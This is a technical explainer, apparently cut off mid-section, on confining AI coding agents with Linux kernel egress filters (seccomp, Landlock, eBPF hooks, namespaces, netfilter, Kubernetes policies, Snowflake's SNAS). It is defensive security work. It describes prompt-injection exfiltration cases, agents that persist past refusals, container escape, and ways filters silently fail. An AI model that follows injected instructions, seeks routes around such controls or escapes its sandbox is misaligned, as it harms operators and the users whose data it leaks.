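# Kernel-level egress controls and cryptographic workload identity for AI agents

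## What has to be controlled, and against whom

Kernel-level egress controls and cryptographic workload identity limit what an AI agent can do over a network. Egress is network traffic leaving a machine, container or sandbox. An egress control in the operating-system kernel decides which outbound connections to allow, usually by using an allow-list of permitted destinations and refusing all others. A workload identity belongs to a running program rather than a person. The program can prove its identity cryptographically, so a service can verify which program is connecting before responding. Operators used both controls on ordinary servers before AI agents existed. Agents add a new reason to use them, because an agent writes and runs code that nobody has reviewed.

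An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The agent receives a goal, reasons over the text in its context, picks a tool and its arguments, observes the result, and repeats until it judges the goal met (Podala Narasimha, 2026, *Containing the Autonomous Operator*). A tool is any function that the software lets the model invoke, from reading a file to running a shell command. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. These agents read and write a developer's files, run shell commands, start sub-agents, fetch web pages and call remote services, by default with the full authority of the user who launched them.

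### From a decision to a request

For example, a company might run a coding agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code inside it can reach. The agent finds out why software builds fail and proposes fixes. It needs access to two network services. It may read build records from the company's build service, an internal API (an interface through which programs request data or operations) at builds.internal, and download libraries from a package registry at packages.internal. It may not alter build records or publish packages, and it has no reason to contact any other machine.

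When the agent decides to look at build 4127, the following happens:

1. The model produces text that calls for a shell command: download the record of build 4127 from builds.internal.
2. The agent's software hands the command to a shell, and the shell starts a download program such as curl. Each running program is a process with memory of its own. A process that another process starts is its child, so curl is here the agent's grandchild.
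3. curl looks up builds.internal in the domain name system (DNS) and gets back a numeric address. The lookup is itself outbound traffic.
4. curl calls on the kernel to open a connection to that address. The kernel is the privileged core of the operating system. Ordinary programs run outside it, in user space, where they cannot drive the network hardware; they have to go through the kernel by means of system calls. The system call for opening a connection is connect(). The manual page for it that Arch Linux publishes lists an error for the case where a local firewall rule stops the attempt. If no rule does, the kernel sends the first packet.
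5. curl and the build service set up encryption, and curl sends the API request itself, together with a credential.

Steps 2 to 5 are the same for any program. By step 4, the kernel can use the process, address and port to decide whether to allow the connection. The system call does not include the model's reason for requesting it.

### Signatures, certificates, TLS and tokens

Step 5 relies on public-key cryptography. A program generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone who has the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A public key does not include a name, so a certificate ties the key to one, such as builds.internal. The certificate is a short document signed by a certificate authority whose own public key the checking party already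 trusts.

TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects most web traffic, combines these pieces. Rescorla's *RFC 9846* specifies the handshake for the current version. The client and server first exchange random values and key shares, from which both derive the same encryption keys. The server then sends its certificate and a signature over the handshake made with the matching private key. The signature shows that the party on this connection holds the private key; the certificate alone would prove little, because anyone can copy it. From then on, an eavesdropper can see how much data passes but cannot read it, and cannot change it without detection.

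TLS always authenticates the server, but client authentication is optional. Usually, builds.internal proves its name to curl without curl authenticating itself. If the server requests a certificate, the client also sends one, along with a signature, which is called mutual TLS.

The more familiar way for a client to show that it deserves an answer is a bearer token, a string that it places in the request:

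```
GET /builds/4127 HTTP/1.1
Host: builds.internal
Authorization: Bearer 7Qk2xV9d...
```

An authorization server issues the token, which represents a scope (the operations it permits) and a period of validity. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Someone who copies the token out of a log file can do whatever it permits until it expires, so *RFC 6750* requires TLS for sending one, and operators prefer short lifetimes.

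### Three questions

An operator who wants to restrict the coding agent to its two services has to answer three separate questions. Much confusion in this field comes from assuming that a good answer to one also answers the others.

The kernel can allow or block an outgoing connection based on its destination, even when TLS hides everything else, because it needs the destination address in the clear to route the traffic (Gopalakrishna, 2026, *Connection Escrow*). For the coding agent, it should allow connections only to builds.internal and packages.internal. Filtering by destination is coarse, though. Docker warns users of its agent sandboxes that the network filter restricts which domains a process can reach but does not inspect the traffic, so a rule allowing GitHub allows everything on GitHub, including content uploaded by strangers. Docker advises allowing only domains the user would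 trust with the data. Checking the requests as well gives finer control.

The build service has to establish who is making a request. A network address is poor evidence of this, since many workloads can share one and a new workload can inherit an old one's. The "zero trust" school of security architecture stopped relying on addresses for this reason. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) summarizes the school's rule as authorizing each request based on identity, resource and current context rather than network location.

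The next question is what the request may do. Requests to read and to delete the record of build 4127 go from the same client to the same address over the same kind of connection, and differ only in the operation. The standard for bearer tokens assigns this question and the previous one different error codes. A server should answer 401 (unauthorized) if the token has expired or is otherwise invalid, and 403 (forbidden) if the token is valid but the request needs higher privileges than the token carries. Our agent's attempt to delete a record should get a 403, even though its connection was allowed and its credential was genuine.

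None of the three answers can replace another. Even a flawless allow-list won't stop the agent from deleting build records if its token permits deletion. The agent could post the company's source code to a stranger's server despite a flawless token system, because that server doesn't require a token.

### Why a proxy setting does not bind the agent

A common way to control outbound requests is to pass them through an egress proxy, a server that can check, log or change them. The simplest way to direct requests to the proxy is to set an environment variable, a named piece of text that a process inherits from its parent. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), a practitioner's guide to OpenAI's coding agent, explains that when a permission profile allows network access, Codex starts a proxy on the local machine and sets the variables HTTP_PROXY and ALL_PROXY in the environment of every subprocess.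 Programs that follow the convention of reading these variables send their requests to the proxy.

But following it is voluntary, because the variables sit in the agent's own user space, where the agent's code can change them, and some programs never read them. *proxy agents* (2026), a developer's account of building such a sandbox, concludes that enforcement has to happen below the application layer, and that the proxy only applies policy on the one outbound path that remains. Gopalakrishna makes the same case against gateways and hooks in software libraries, and supports it by directly comparing a proxy with a kernel rule.

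A kernel rule is effective because of step 4. A program needs the system call to open a connection, whatever language it is written in and whatever variables it has read. The operator attaches the rule to the whole sandbox, so it covers the agent, the shell, curl and any program the agent writes later. The untrusted code triggers the check each time it calls connect(), but cannot tamper with it because the check runs inside the kernel.

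The two devices work well together. In a design published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the web server NGINX acts as the proxy, and firewall rules drop all other outbound traffic. The boundary is then "a property of the architecture, not a policy we hope the application respects". The environment variable remains as a convenience, but a program that ignores it gets no connection.

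Checks inside the agent's tools have the same weakness as the proxy setting. Li and colleagues found that the agents they studied check access in individual tools, not at the process level, so a file blocked in the file tool may still be accessible through the shell. Operating systems solved this problem long ago. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that they enforce privilege boundaries below the user process, whereas many of today's personal-assistant agents keep the model, the core software, the tools and file access in a single trust domain.

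### Four adversaries

Whether a control is good enough depends on what it has to withstand. The four adversaries here are ordered from weakest to strongest by capability, because motive has much less effect on whether a kernel-level control can stop them.

The weakest threat is an agent that makes mistakes, with no attacker involved. Podala Narasimha calls this benign failure, in which model error, hallucination or a feedback loop leads to a harmful action. The coding agent might guess at a package registry's address, or retry a failed request a thousand times. Advisory controls help a fair amount here, since an agent that merely makes mistakes will usually go through the proxy named in its settings.

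The next threat is an honest agent misled by prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will process so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in content that the agent retrieves, such as a web page, a support ticket or, in our example, the log of a failed build. This works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the retrieved text as one stream of tokens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and security companies, describes a case in which a prompt hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secrets such as API keys and send them to an attacker's server. Claude Code required human approval for many network-capable commands but exempted the one used in this case. An egress rule would check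 the destination, which approving commands by name does not do.

Network controls are especially important against this second adversary. Podala Narasimha cites an observation popularised by the developer Simon Willison that serious harm typically requires three things in one session: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate externally or change state. The coding agent needs the first two because it has to read logs and source code. An operator can most easily remove external communication, but the token must still limit the agent's power to change state on permitted services.

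The third adversary is hostile code running inside the sandbox. It may arrive in a library that the agent installs, or the agent may write it on an injector's instructions. Gopalakrishna grants this adversary full control of everything in the sandbox, so it can start any program and try to connect to any address over any protocol. It cannot escape the sandbox or gain administrator rights on the machine. Nothing inside the sandbox counts as a control against this adversary, whether a setting, a library or the agent's own good behaviour. Gopalakrishna therefore presents a kernel check on connections as effective against hostile code, but a content check in the agent's memory as effective only against hostile input to an honest agent.

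An agent that pursues its own goal and keeps looking for other routes after each refusal also belongs with the third adversary, because it can write and run any program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise holds that the requirements are the same whether a prohibited action results from outside manipulation, model error or misaligned objectives.

The fourth and strongest adversary controls the host. With administrator rights, it can detach the kernel's filters and read the keys stored on the machine, so defenders can't rely on any control there. The remaining controls are elsewhere: services that check each request, tokens that expire, and an identity issuer that can stop renewing them. How hard it is for the third adversary to become the fourth depends on the strength of the sandbox. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, and a single kernel vulnerability can be enough for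 an escape, so Podala Narasimha recommends running generated code under gVisor, which puts a second kernel in user space between the code and the host, or Kata Containers, which gives each workload a small virtual machine.

### What has to be trusted

With three of these adversaries, the model may already be acting against its operator or may not be involved at all. Podala Narasimha's first principle is therefore that the model is not a security boundary, so every control must hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent. Alignment training, system prompts and input classifiers make misbehaviour less likely but cannot rule it out. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the long-established criteria for a reference monitor, the component that checks each access against a policy. It must be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof and verifiable, and rules in a prompt meet none of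 these conditions.

Even as models become more robust, it still seems right to decide permissions outside the model and use model-level defences as well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort and make agents slower and less useful. But it argues that natural-language instructions are ambiguous and model behaviour varies from run to run, so a decision that rests on the model alone can't be checked against a fixed specification. A second model used as a monitor has the same problem. A stronger objection to relying on outside controls is that a capable enough agent will find their flaws, and the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face supports this concern.

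The parts of a system that must work for a guarantee to hold make up its trusted computing base. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry defines this as the totality of protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that enforce a security policy. Only a failure inside the base can break the guarantee.

For the coding agent, the answer to the first question depends on the kernel and the software that loads rules into it. The answers to the second and third depend on whatever issues identities and tokens, and on the two services that check them. The controls also depend on the egress proxy, if there is one, and on the written policy, because a kernel that correctly enforces a mistaken allow-list still lets the wrong connection out. They don't depend on the model, the agent's software, its child processes or any library in the sandbox.

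*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted base, so each interface that the agent can reach has to withstand hostile input, much as a kernel must safely handle any system call from a hostile process. Each component added to the base gives the operator more to defend, which favours small, single-purpose components. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) adds that any change to the base or its boundary calls for a new assessment. For example, if the company later lets packages.internal fetch libraries from the public internet on the agent's behalf, the operator also has to control the registry's own outbound requests, even though the agent's allow-list has not changed.

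## How the Linux kernel stops an outbound connection

The operator wants the coding agent to connect to builds.internal and packages.internal and to nothing else, and Linux offers several places to put that rule. When curl calls connect(), the call runs through a sequence of kernel code before any packet leaves the machine, and a control at each of these stages can refuse it:

```
connect()
  1. seccomp filter on the system call
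  2. Linux Security Modules, including Landlock
  3. eBPF connect hook on the process's cgroup
  4. route lookup in the process's network namespace
     (the kernel then builds the first packet)
  5. netfilter firewall rules
  6. eBPF packet filter on the cgroup
  7. traffic-control filter on the network interface
```

During the first four stages, the kernel is working on behalf of the calling process, so a rule can depend on which process is calling. From stage 5 on, the kernel is handling a packet whose headers contain exact addresses and ports, but linking the packet to a process takes extra work.

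### Seccomp

A process that uses seccomp gives the kernel a small filter program, which the kernel runs on every later system call by that process or its children. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the system call's number and argument values but can't follow a pointer into the process's memory. This restriction is deliberate, because the memory could change after the filter reads it and before the kernel uses it. A program passes the destination to connect() as a pointer, so seccomp can block every connect() call, but it can't allow connections to builds.internal while blocking connections to other servers.

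Seccomp is more useful one call earlier, at socket(), which curl calls to create the socket it will send and receive through. Curl passes the address family, socket type and protocol as plain numbers, so a filter can allow ordinary TCP and UDP sockets and refuse the rarer kinds. Refusing them is useful because some of the later controls cover only TCP and UDP. Any process can install a filter without administrator rights if it first sets no_new_privs, a flag that stops it and its children from gaining privileges by running another program. The documentation warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build one.

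### Landlock and other security modules

The Linux Security Module framework (LSM) places checkpoints throughout the kernel where an added module can veto an operation that the ordinary permission rules would allow. Landlock is one such module, and it suits agents because it requires no administrator rights. A launcher program defines a set of rules, applies them to itself and then starts the agent. The agent and every program it starts inherit those rules. According to the module's official documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), a restricted process can add restrictions but never remove any.

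A Landlock network rule specifies a port number but no address, so it can limit the agent to port 443, the usual port for HTTPS, but not to particular servers. The rules apply to both IPv4 and IPv6. TCP rules arrived in Linux 6.7, as Phoronix's *Landlock Access Controls Extended To Networking With Linux 6.7* reports. Cervesato (2026), in *landlock08*, a patch to the Linux Test Project's test suite, dates UDP rules to Linux 7.2. On earlier kernels, Landlock leaves UDP unrestricted, so another control has to cover it. The TCP rules apply only to TCP sockets. Salaün lists a correction that stopped them from applying to related protocols such as SCTP and Multipath TCP, so a launcher that relies on Landlock should add a seccomp filter that refuses those sockets.

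An operator with administrator rights can attach their own program to the LSM checkpoint for connect(). The program receives the full destination address, so it can enforce an allow-list of servers, which Landlock can't. Gopalakrishna points out that the program runs before any packet exists but must allow or refuse the connection immediately, using information already on the machine. The program can check a fixed allow-list within those limits.

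### eBPF and its verifier

Such a program usually uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, verified programs at fixed points inside the kernel. An eBPF program can read and write maps, tables that the operator's software can also change from outside the kernel. An allow-list normally sits in a map, so the operator can update it without replacing the program.

Faulty code in the kernel can crash or compromise the whole machine, so a kernel component called the verifier analyses each eBPF program before it is loaded. According to *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the verifier checks that control flow is bounded, memory accesses are valid, and calls to the kernel's helper functions are correctly typed. It rejects a program if it can't establish these properties, even if the program is safe.

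Programmers have to keep their filters simple as a result. Gopalakrishna's connection filter has 98 instructions and no backward jumps. *SNAS* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at the data company Snowflake had to prove explicit bounds for their loops, move temporary data out of the small stack into maps, and split their filter into several programs that run one after another. The verifier checks that a filter is safe to run, but it doesn't check whether the allow-list contains the right destinations.

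### The connect hook on a cgroup

An agent's cgroup is a good place to attach an eBPF program. A cgroup is a kernel grouping of processes that child processes inherit, and container software already puts each container in one. A program on the connect hook receives the destination address and port, the address family, the socket type and the protocol, according to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK_ADDR*. If the program refuses the connect call, a process such as curl gets an error and no packet leaves.

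The program can also overwrite the connection's destination. An operator can use this to redirect every connection to an egress proxy, even when the connecting application ignores HTTP_PROXY. Gopalakrishna uses the same technique to hold a connection while an outside service decides whether to allow it.

A full filter consists of four programs, one for connect() and one for sendmsg() in each address family. IPv4 and IPv6 have separate hooks, and the sendmsg() programs cover UDP datagrams, which an application can send straight to an address without calling connect() first. If several filters apply to the same cgroup, any one of them can block the traffic.

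Attaching these programs requires administrator rights on the host. This helps a company that runs its own sandboxes, because the agent lacks those rights and can't detach the filter. A developer who wants to confine an agent on a machine someone else manages may be limited to Landlock and seccomp.

### A network namespace with no outside route

If curl's call gets past the connect hook, the kernel looks for a route to the destination in the process's network namespace, a separate set of network interfaces and routes that the kernel gives to a group of processes. A new namespace contains only a loopback interface, which carries traffic between programs in the same namespace. If the namespace has no route to builds.internal, connect() fails with the error "network is unreachable". This restriction needs no allow-list, which could be misconfigured, and it covers TCP, UDP, IPv4 and IPv6 equally.

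Creating a network namespace requires administrator rights, which Linux divides into separate privileges called capabilities. Salaün describes how an ordinary process can get these rights in a limited form. The process first creates a user namespace, where it holds every capability. These capabilities apply only to resources that belong to the new namespace, but they are enough to create a network namespace.

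The coding agent can't work without any network access, so the operator adds one way out. This can be a veth pair (a virtual cable with one end in the sandbox's namespace and the other in the host's) or a UNIX-domain socket (a channel between programs on the same machine) that leads to an egress proxy. UNIX sockets that have a path in the file system work across network namespaces, so the operator should make sure the sandbox doesn't contain another service's socket, such as the one that controls the container engine. Landlock has been able to restrict UNIX sockets that have a path since version 9 of its interface.

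### Filters on packets

Netfilter is the kernel's firewall, which administrators configure with iptables or nftables. Its rules can match a packet's protocol, address and port and, if a local program sent the packet, the sender's user ID or cgroup. Gopalakrishna offers a netfilter rule on the agent's user ID as a fallback for machines that can't load eBPF programs. This rule applies only while the agent keeps that user ID, so the agent must run unprivileged. A rule on a cgroup, by contrast, applies to a child process whatever its user ID.

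Netfilter can also queue a packet until a program outside the kernel accepts or drops it. Gopalakrishna rejected this approach because the program has to search for the process that sent the packet, and on a busy machine it can identify the wrong process.

Two more filters use eBPF. The first attaches to a cgroup and runs on each packet to or from the cgroup's processes, dropping the packet if it returns 0 (eBPF Docs, *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SKB*). The second, a traffic-control filter, attaches to a network interface instead (*Cgroup SKB*, in the documentation for the eBPF library Aya). It covers everything that sends through the interface, and the operator can attach it to the host's end of a veth pair, outside the sandbox.

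A connect hook checks a connection only when it opens, so if the operator later removes packages.internal from the allow-list, a download already in progress continues. A packet filter checks every packet and blocks the rest of the download, unless its rules accept all packets from established connections, as many firewall configurations do for speed. After tightening a policy, an operator should close existing connections or restart the sandbox.

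| Control | What a rule can depend on | Which processes it covers | TCP, UDP and IPv6 | Rights needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | System call and its plain arguments; no destination | The process and its children | Can refuse each as a class | None, with no_new_privs |
| Landlock | Destination port | The process and its children | TCP from Linux 6.7, UDP from 7.2; IPv4 and IPv6 | None, with no_new_privs |
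| eBPF program on an LSM checkpoint | Process, socket, address, port | All on the machine, unless the program selects some | All; unconnected UDP needs a second checkpoint | Administrator |
| eBPF connect and sendmsg hooks | Process, cgroup, address, port, protocol | All in the cgroup, including children | TCP and UDP; separate programs for IPv4 and IPv6 | Administrator |
| Network namespace with no outside route | Nothing; there is no way out | All in the namespace, including children | All | Administrator, or a user namespace |
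| Netfilter | Packet headers; user ID or cgroup of a local sender | All in the namespace | All; iptables keeps IPv6 rules in a separate list | Network administrator for the namespace |
| eBPF packet filter on a cgroup | Packet contents and cgroup | All in the cgroup, including children | All | Administrator |
| Traffic-control filter | Packet contents | All that send through the interface | All | Network administrator for the interface's namespace |

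### A default-deny rule set for the coding agent

For the coding agent, a sensible combination is a network namespace of its own, a check on each call, and a second check on each packet at the host's end of the veth pair. In pseudocode:

```
allowed = {
    (TCP, 10.20.0.11, 443),    # builds.internal
    (TCP, 10.20.0.12, 443),    # packages.internal
    (UDP, 10.20.0.53, 53),     # the company's DNS resolver
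    (TCP, 10.20.0.53, 53)
}

# runs on connect() and sendmsg(), for IPv4 and IPv6,
# for every process in the agent's cgroup
function check_call(protocol, address, port):
    if address is loopback:
        return ALLOW
    if (protocol, address, port) in allowed:
        return ALLOW
    refused_calls += 1
    return REFUSE

# runs on every IP packet that leaves the sandbox
function check_packet(packet):
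    if (packet.protocol, packet.address, packet.port) in allowed:
        return PASS
    dropped_packets += 1
    return DROP
```

When curl fetches the record of build 4127, it first sends a lookup to the resolver at 10.20.0.53, which the third entry allows. It then connects to 10.20.0.11 on port 443, which the first entry allows. Suppose the build log contains an injected instruction and the agent tries to post source code to 203.0.113.9. That address is not in the set, so check_call refuses the connection and curl reports an error within microseconds. Connecting to the same server over IPv6 also fails, because the set contains no IPv6 addresses. A request to delete build 4127 passes both checks, so blocking it depends on the token.

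The rules do not list 203.0.113.9 because they deny connections by default and list only the destinations that the agent's work requires. A list of forbidden addresses would need to include every server that an attacker might rent.

The second function covers two cases that the first cannot: connections already open when the operator attached the program, and protocols other than TCP and UDP. It is also outside the sandbox, so it keeps working if something goes wrong inside.

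The loopback exception is safe only because the sandbox has its own network namespace. In that namespace, 127.0.0.1 reaches other programs in the sandbox, such as a test server the agent started. In the host's namespace, the same address would reach the host's services.

The set contains numeric addresses because connect() receives a numeric address, not a hostname. If builds.internal moves to another machine, the set has to be kept correct, which is part of the harder problem of filtering by hostname.

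### Kubernetes NetworkPolicy

Many companies would run the agent on Kubernetes, software that distributes containers across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and the containers of a pod run together on one machine. To restrict a pod's outbound connections, the operator writes a NetworkPolicy. For the coding agent it looks like this, in shortened form:

```
kind: NetworkPolicy
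applies to: pods with the label app=coding-agent
policy type: Egress
allow:
  - to 10.20.0.11 and 10.20.0.12, port TCP 443
  - to 10.20.0.53, ports UDP 53 and TCP 53
```

Kubernetes only stores this text. The cluster's network plugin, such as Calico or Cilium, enforces it through an agent program on each machine. That program watches for new policies and pods and works out which local pods each policy selects. If a policy describes destinations by label, such as "app=builds", the program replaces the label with the current addresses of the matching pods. It then writes the result into the kernel as a chain of netfilter rules or as eBPF programs with maps, depending on the plugin. The program updates the addresses when a pod starts or stops.

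Once an egress policy selects a pod, the plugin blocks every outbound connection that no policy allows. If several policies select the same pod, their permissions add up, so an operator can't remove a permission by adding another NetworkPolicy and has to edit or delete the one that grants it.

A NetworkPolicy always applies to a whole pod. Each pod has its own network namespace, which its containers share, along with one address and one interface. At that interface, packets from the agent's container look the same as packets from the container beside it, so the plugin can't tell them apart. Operators often run an egress proxy in the same pod as the program it serves, but a policy that lets the proxy reach the internet then lets the agent reach it too. The operator should instead give the proxy its own pod and let the agent's pod connect only to that one. A cgroup hook could apply different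 rules within a pod, since every container has its own cgroup, but the operator would have to build that separately because NetworkPolicy doesn't support per-container rules.

### Snowflake's double check

Sharma and colleagues describe a production system that combines most of these parts and adds a check on another machine. SNAS, short for Secure Network Access in Snowpark, controls outbound connections from code that Snowflake's customers write in Python, Java and other languages and run next to their data. Its threat model covers malicious customer code and also host machines that an attacker may have taken over. General-purpose Kubernetes plugins, by contrast, trust the policy software on each host. SNAS works as follows:

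1. The customer lists the permitted hostnames or address ranges and attaches the list to a function. When a job calls the function, Snowflake's control plane checks that the job may use the list, looks up the hostnames, and compiles a set of address and port pairs for this job alone. It signs this policy with Ed25519, a public-key signature scheme, and sends it to the host that will run the job and to a group of egress proxies. The policy expires when the job ends.
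2. The job runs in a sandbox with its own network namespace and a veth pair. At the host's end of the pair, an eBPF traffic-control filter compares each packet's destination with the policy. It drops and logs anything the policy doesn't list, including attempts to reach other sandboxes or Snowflake's own infrastructure.
3. The host wraps each permitted packet in an outer packet addressed to an egress proxy. It uses GENEVE, a standard format for such wrapping that has room for extra fields, and puts the ID of the job's policy in one of them. The original packet stays intact inside.
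4. The proxy unwraps the packet, reads the policy ID, and checks the destination a second time against its own copy of the policy. It verified the signature before loading that copy. Only the control plane holds the signing key, so a compromised host can't add a destination to the policy without invalidating the signature, which would make the proxy reject the policy and raise an alert.
5. If the destination passes, the proxy replaces the sandbox's private address with its own public one and forwards the packet.

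The signature protects a policy's content, but the host still writes the policy ID on each packet. Snowflake therefore requires each host to send attestation data, which is evidence about what the host is and what it may do. The proxies use this data to check that the host is authorised to run jobs for the customer's account. Because the check Sharma and colleagues describe concerns the account, it seems to protect customers from each other more firmly than it separates the same customer's jobs.

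If a proxy fails, the connections through it break and the customer's code has to reconnect through another proxy. Traffic does not fall back to a direct internet connection, so the system fails closed.

The eBPF check took less than 10 microseconds for 90% of packets and less than 50 for 99%, while a proxy in user space added at least ten times as much per request. A single connection through the whole system reached over 90% of the network card's maximum speed. SNAS also limits each job's bandwidth. It kept within 2% of the configured rate, compared with 8% for a standard Linux traffic shaper. The system had been in production for two years in all of Snowflake's regions and handled millions of jobs a day.

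These are the company's own figures, and the paper includes no outside confirmation of them. They cover customers' code in general. The paper mentions AI workloads that fetch context from outside services as one of four kinds of use, but it reports no trial with an agent that kept trying to get past the controls. Sharma and colleagues add that the first check has blocked many violations and that they have seen none get past both checks, but they stress that this is not a formal guarantee. The record is also limited as evidence because a connection that both checks wrongly allowed would look much like a legitimate one in the logs.

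SNAS restricts connections only by address and port. It can't read the path or content of an encrypted request, and its policies stay fixed while a job runs. It would block the coding agent's post to 203.0.113.9 at two separate points, but the agent's request to delete build 4127 would pass both.

### When the kernel itself is the target

A kernel bug that lets hostile code escape from a container could also let that code control the kernel's filters. This is a serious reason not to rely on a container and a cgroup hook alone.

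Operators can reduce the risk by limiting how much of the kernel the sandbox can reach. Seccomp does this by refusing system calls the agent doesn't need. User namespaces are a particular concern because a process that creates one gains capabilities inside it, which let it call kernel code that ordinary programs normally can't. The October 2026 edition of Salaün's documentation adds Landlock rules that deny the creation of namespaces and the use of capabilities. It advises setting both, since either alone leaves some of that code exposed.

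A stronger defence is to stop the agent's code from calling the host's kernel directly. Sharma and colleagues explain that gVisor's second kernel, a program called the Sentry, intercepts most of the sandbox's system calls and handles them itself. A microVM, such as those that Kata Containers or Amazon's Firecracker create, runs its own complete kernel. In both designs the operator can put the egress filter on the host's end of the sandbox's virtual interface. Hostile code that takes over the guest kernel (the Sentry or the microVM's kernel) can disable any filter inside the guest, but its packets still have to pass the host's filter. To disable the host's filter too, the code would need a second flaw, either in the host's kernel for gVisor or in the virtualisation layer between guest and host for a microVM.

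Moving the filter outside the guest changes which hooks work. A connect() call in a microVM runs in the guest's kernel, so it never triggers the host's connect hook, and the host receives only packets. The same is true of gVisor with its default network stack. The operator therefore needs a packet filter at the virtual interface, as in SNAS, and cannot write rules for individual processes. This matters little for a sandbox with one agent, because all its processes share one allow-list.

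gVisor and microVMs cost some speed and memory, and neither is free of bugs. They do replace the broad system-call interface of a shared kernel with a narrower one, which is easier to defend. For an agent that reads text from strangers and runs code it has just written, the extra cost seems justified. The second check in SNAS deals with what remains, since it still applies to a host that an attacker controls.

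### Rules that silently do not apply

A missing filter causes no error. The agent's permitted connections still work, and nobody notices that all other connections work too until the agent uses one. All the controls above can fail this way.

Landlock's sample code checks which version of Landlock's interface the kernel supports, drops any rules the kernel is too old for, and runs with the rest. If the kernel lacks Landlock entirely, it prints a message and continues without it. Salaün recommends this best-effort approach to application developers, for whom partial protection is better than none. If an operator depends on the rules, however, the launcher should check the version number and not start the agent if it is below 10, the first version with UDP rules. On versions before 8, a rule set applies only to the thread that installs it and that thread's children, so the launcher has to install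 it before starting other threads.

A process may also lack the privileges it needs to set up filtering. systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines, has IPAddressAllow and IPAddressDeny settings. A user who tried them on services run from an ordinary account found nothing in the manual about whether they worked there. Poettering (2022), in *Using IPAddressAllow/IPAddressDeny on --user scopes*, replied that systemd implements them through eBPF, which the kernel reserves for privileged processes. Running the agent as a system-level service solves this problem.

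Kubernetes accepts and stores a NetworkPolicy even if the cluster's network plugin can't enforce it. Many plugins also can't apply a policy to a pod that uses the host's network namespace, so an agent's pod should never use that namespace. With eBPF hooks, an operator may attach the IPv4 programs but forget the IPv6 ones. The kernel may also detach a program when the software that loaded it exits, unless that software has pinned the attachment. Seccomp has a mode that logs a system call and then lets it run, which is useful for drawing up a policy but must be off before the agent starts. A bigger pitfall, according to the Linux kernel documentation, is that system call numbers can differ between the calling conventions of one processor, so a filter must check the convention as well as the number.

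Inspecting the configuration catches some of these faults. The kernel log contains the line "landlock: Up and running" if Landlock is active, and bpftool lists the eBPF programs attached to each cgroup. But a program can be present and still have an empty or outdated map, so operators also need to test with real connections.

Operators can test the filter from inside the sandbox before starting the agent. The test connects to builds.internal, which should succeed, and then to a server that the operator owns but has left off the allow-list, which should fail. It repeats the second attempt over TCP and UDP, with IPv4 and IPv6, from both the original process and a child process. The operator's server has to be running and reachable from elsewhere, because otherwise the connection would fail even without the filter. The server's log should contain no packets from the test. This check is especially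 important for UDP, because the sender may get no reply even if the datagram arrived. The counter of refused calls should rise by the number of attempts to reach that server. Running the test once with the filter removed checks that it reports a fault when connections get through.

Kernel developers also test these features. In *landlock08*, Vorel (2026) reviewed the Linux Test Project's Landlock test, which checks the port rules on IPv4 and IPv6. Cervesato extended the test to UDP and ran it on a release candidate of Linux 7.2. A pass is evidence that the feature works in that kernel, but not that a particular sandbox has it switched on. The operator's own test should therefore run at every start and after every change of kernel, plugin or sandbox image, and the launcher should refuse to start the agent if the test fails.

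## Filtering by domain name

The coding agent's allow-list contains the address 10.20.0.12, but the operator who wrote it meant packages.internal. Operators prefer names because a service keeps its name when it moves to another machine. The kernel checks addresses, so something has to translate the names into addresses.

A filter can connect the domain name with the IP address at two points during a download. When curl looks up packages.internal, the resolver's reply pairs the name with 10.20.0.12 and includes a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds for which a program may reuse the answer. After connecting, curl sends the ClientHello, the first message of the TLS handshake, which normally includes the server's name unencrypted. Alternatively, the filter can do its own lookup before the agent starts. The table shows one download under each of the three methods.

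| Moment | Resolving in advance | Watching DNS answers | Reading the server name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | The filter looks up packages.internal and puts 10.20.0.12 on the allow-list | The filter loads a rule with the name and no address | The filter loads a rule with the name and no address |
| curl looks up the name | Nothing | The filter checks the name, then adds 10.20.0.12 from the reply | Nothing |
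| curl calls connect() | The filter compares the address with its list | The filter compares the address with its list | The connection opens unchecked |
| curl sends the ClientHello | Nothing | Nothing | The filter compares the name with its list |

### Resolving names in advance

Snowflake's SNAS looks up hostnames once per job, but a filter that runs for longer has to repeat its lookups. F5's *FQDN support for Edge Firewall ACL rules and lists* describes a firewall that sets its refresh interval from the DNS TTL and holds at most 256 different names. Early versions of the network plugin Cilium polled every name in a policy and created a single-address rule for each address returned. Cilium has since deprecated the poller and now collects addresses from the workloads' own lookups.

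When the filter resolves names in advance, nothing the agent does can change the list, so the operator can review or sign it beforehand. But the filter and the agent make separate lookups, and many large services give different addresses to different clients. If the filter received 10.20.0.12 and curl receives 10.20.0.14, the kernel refuses a legitimate download. More dangerously, if the registry gives up 10.20.0.12 and the company assigns it to another machine, the filter admits connections to that machine until the next refresh. The operator can reduce both errors by having the filter and the agent use the same resolver, and by waiting before reusing an old address.

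Advance resolution also can't handle wildcards such as `*.pythonhosted.org`, which covers the hosts that serve files for Python's package index, because no single lookup returns every name under a domain. The operator has to list the full names or use another method.

### Watching DNS answers

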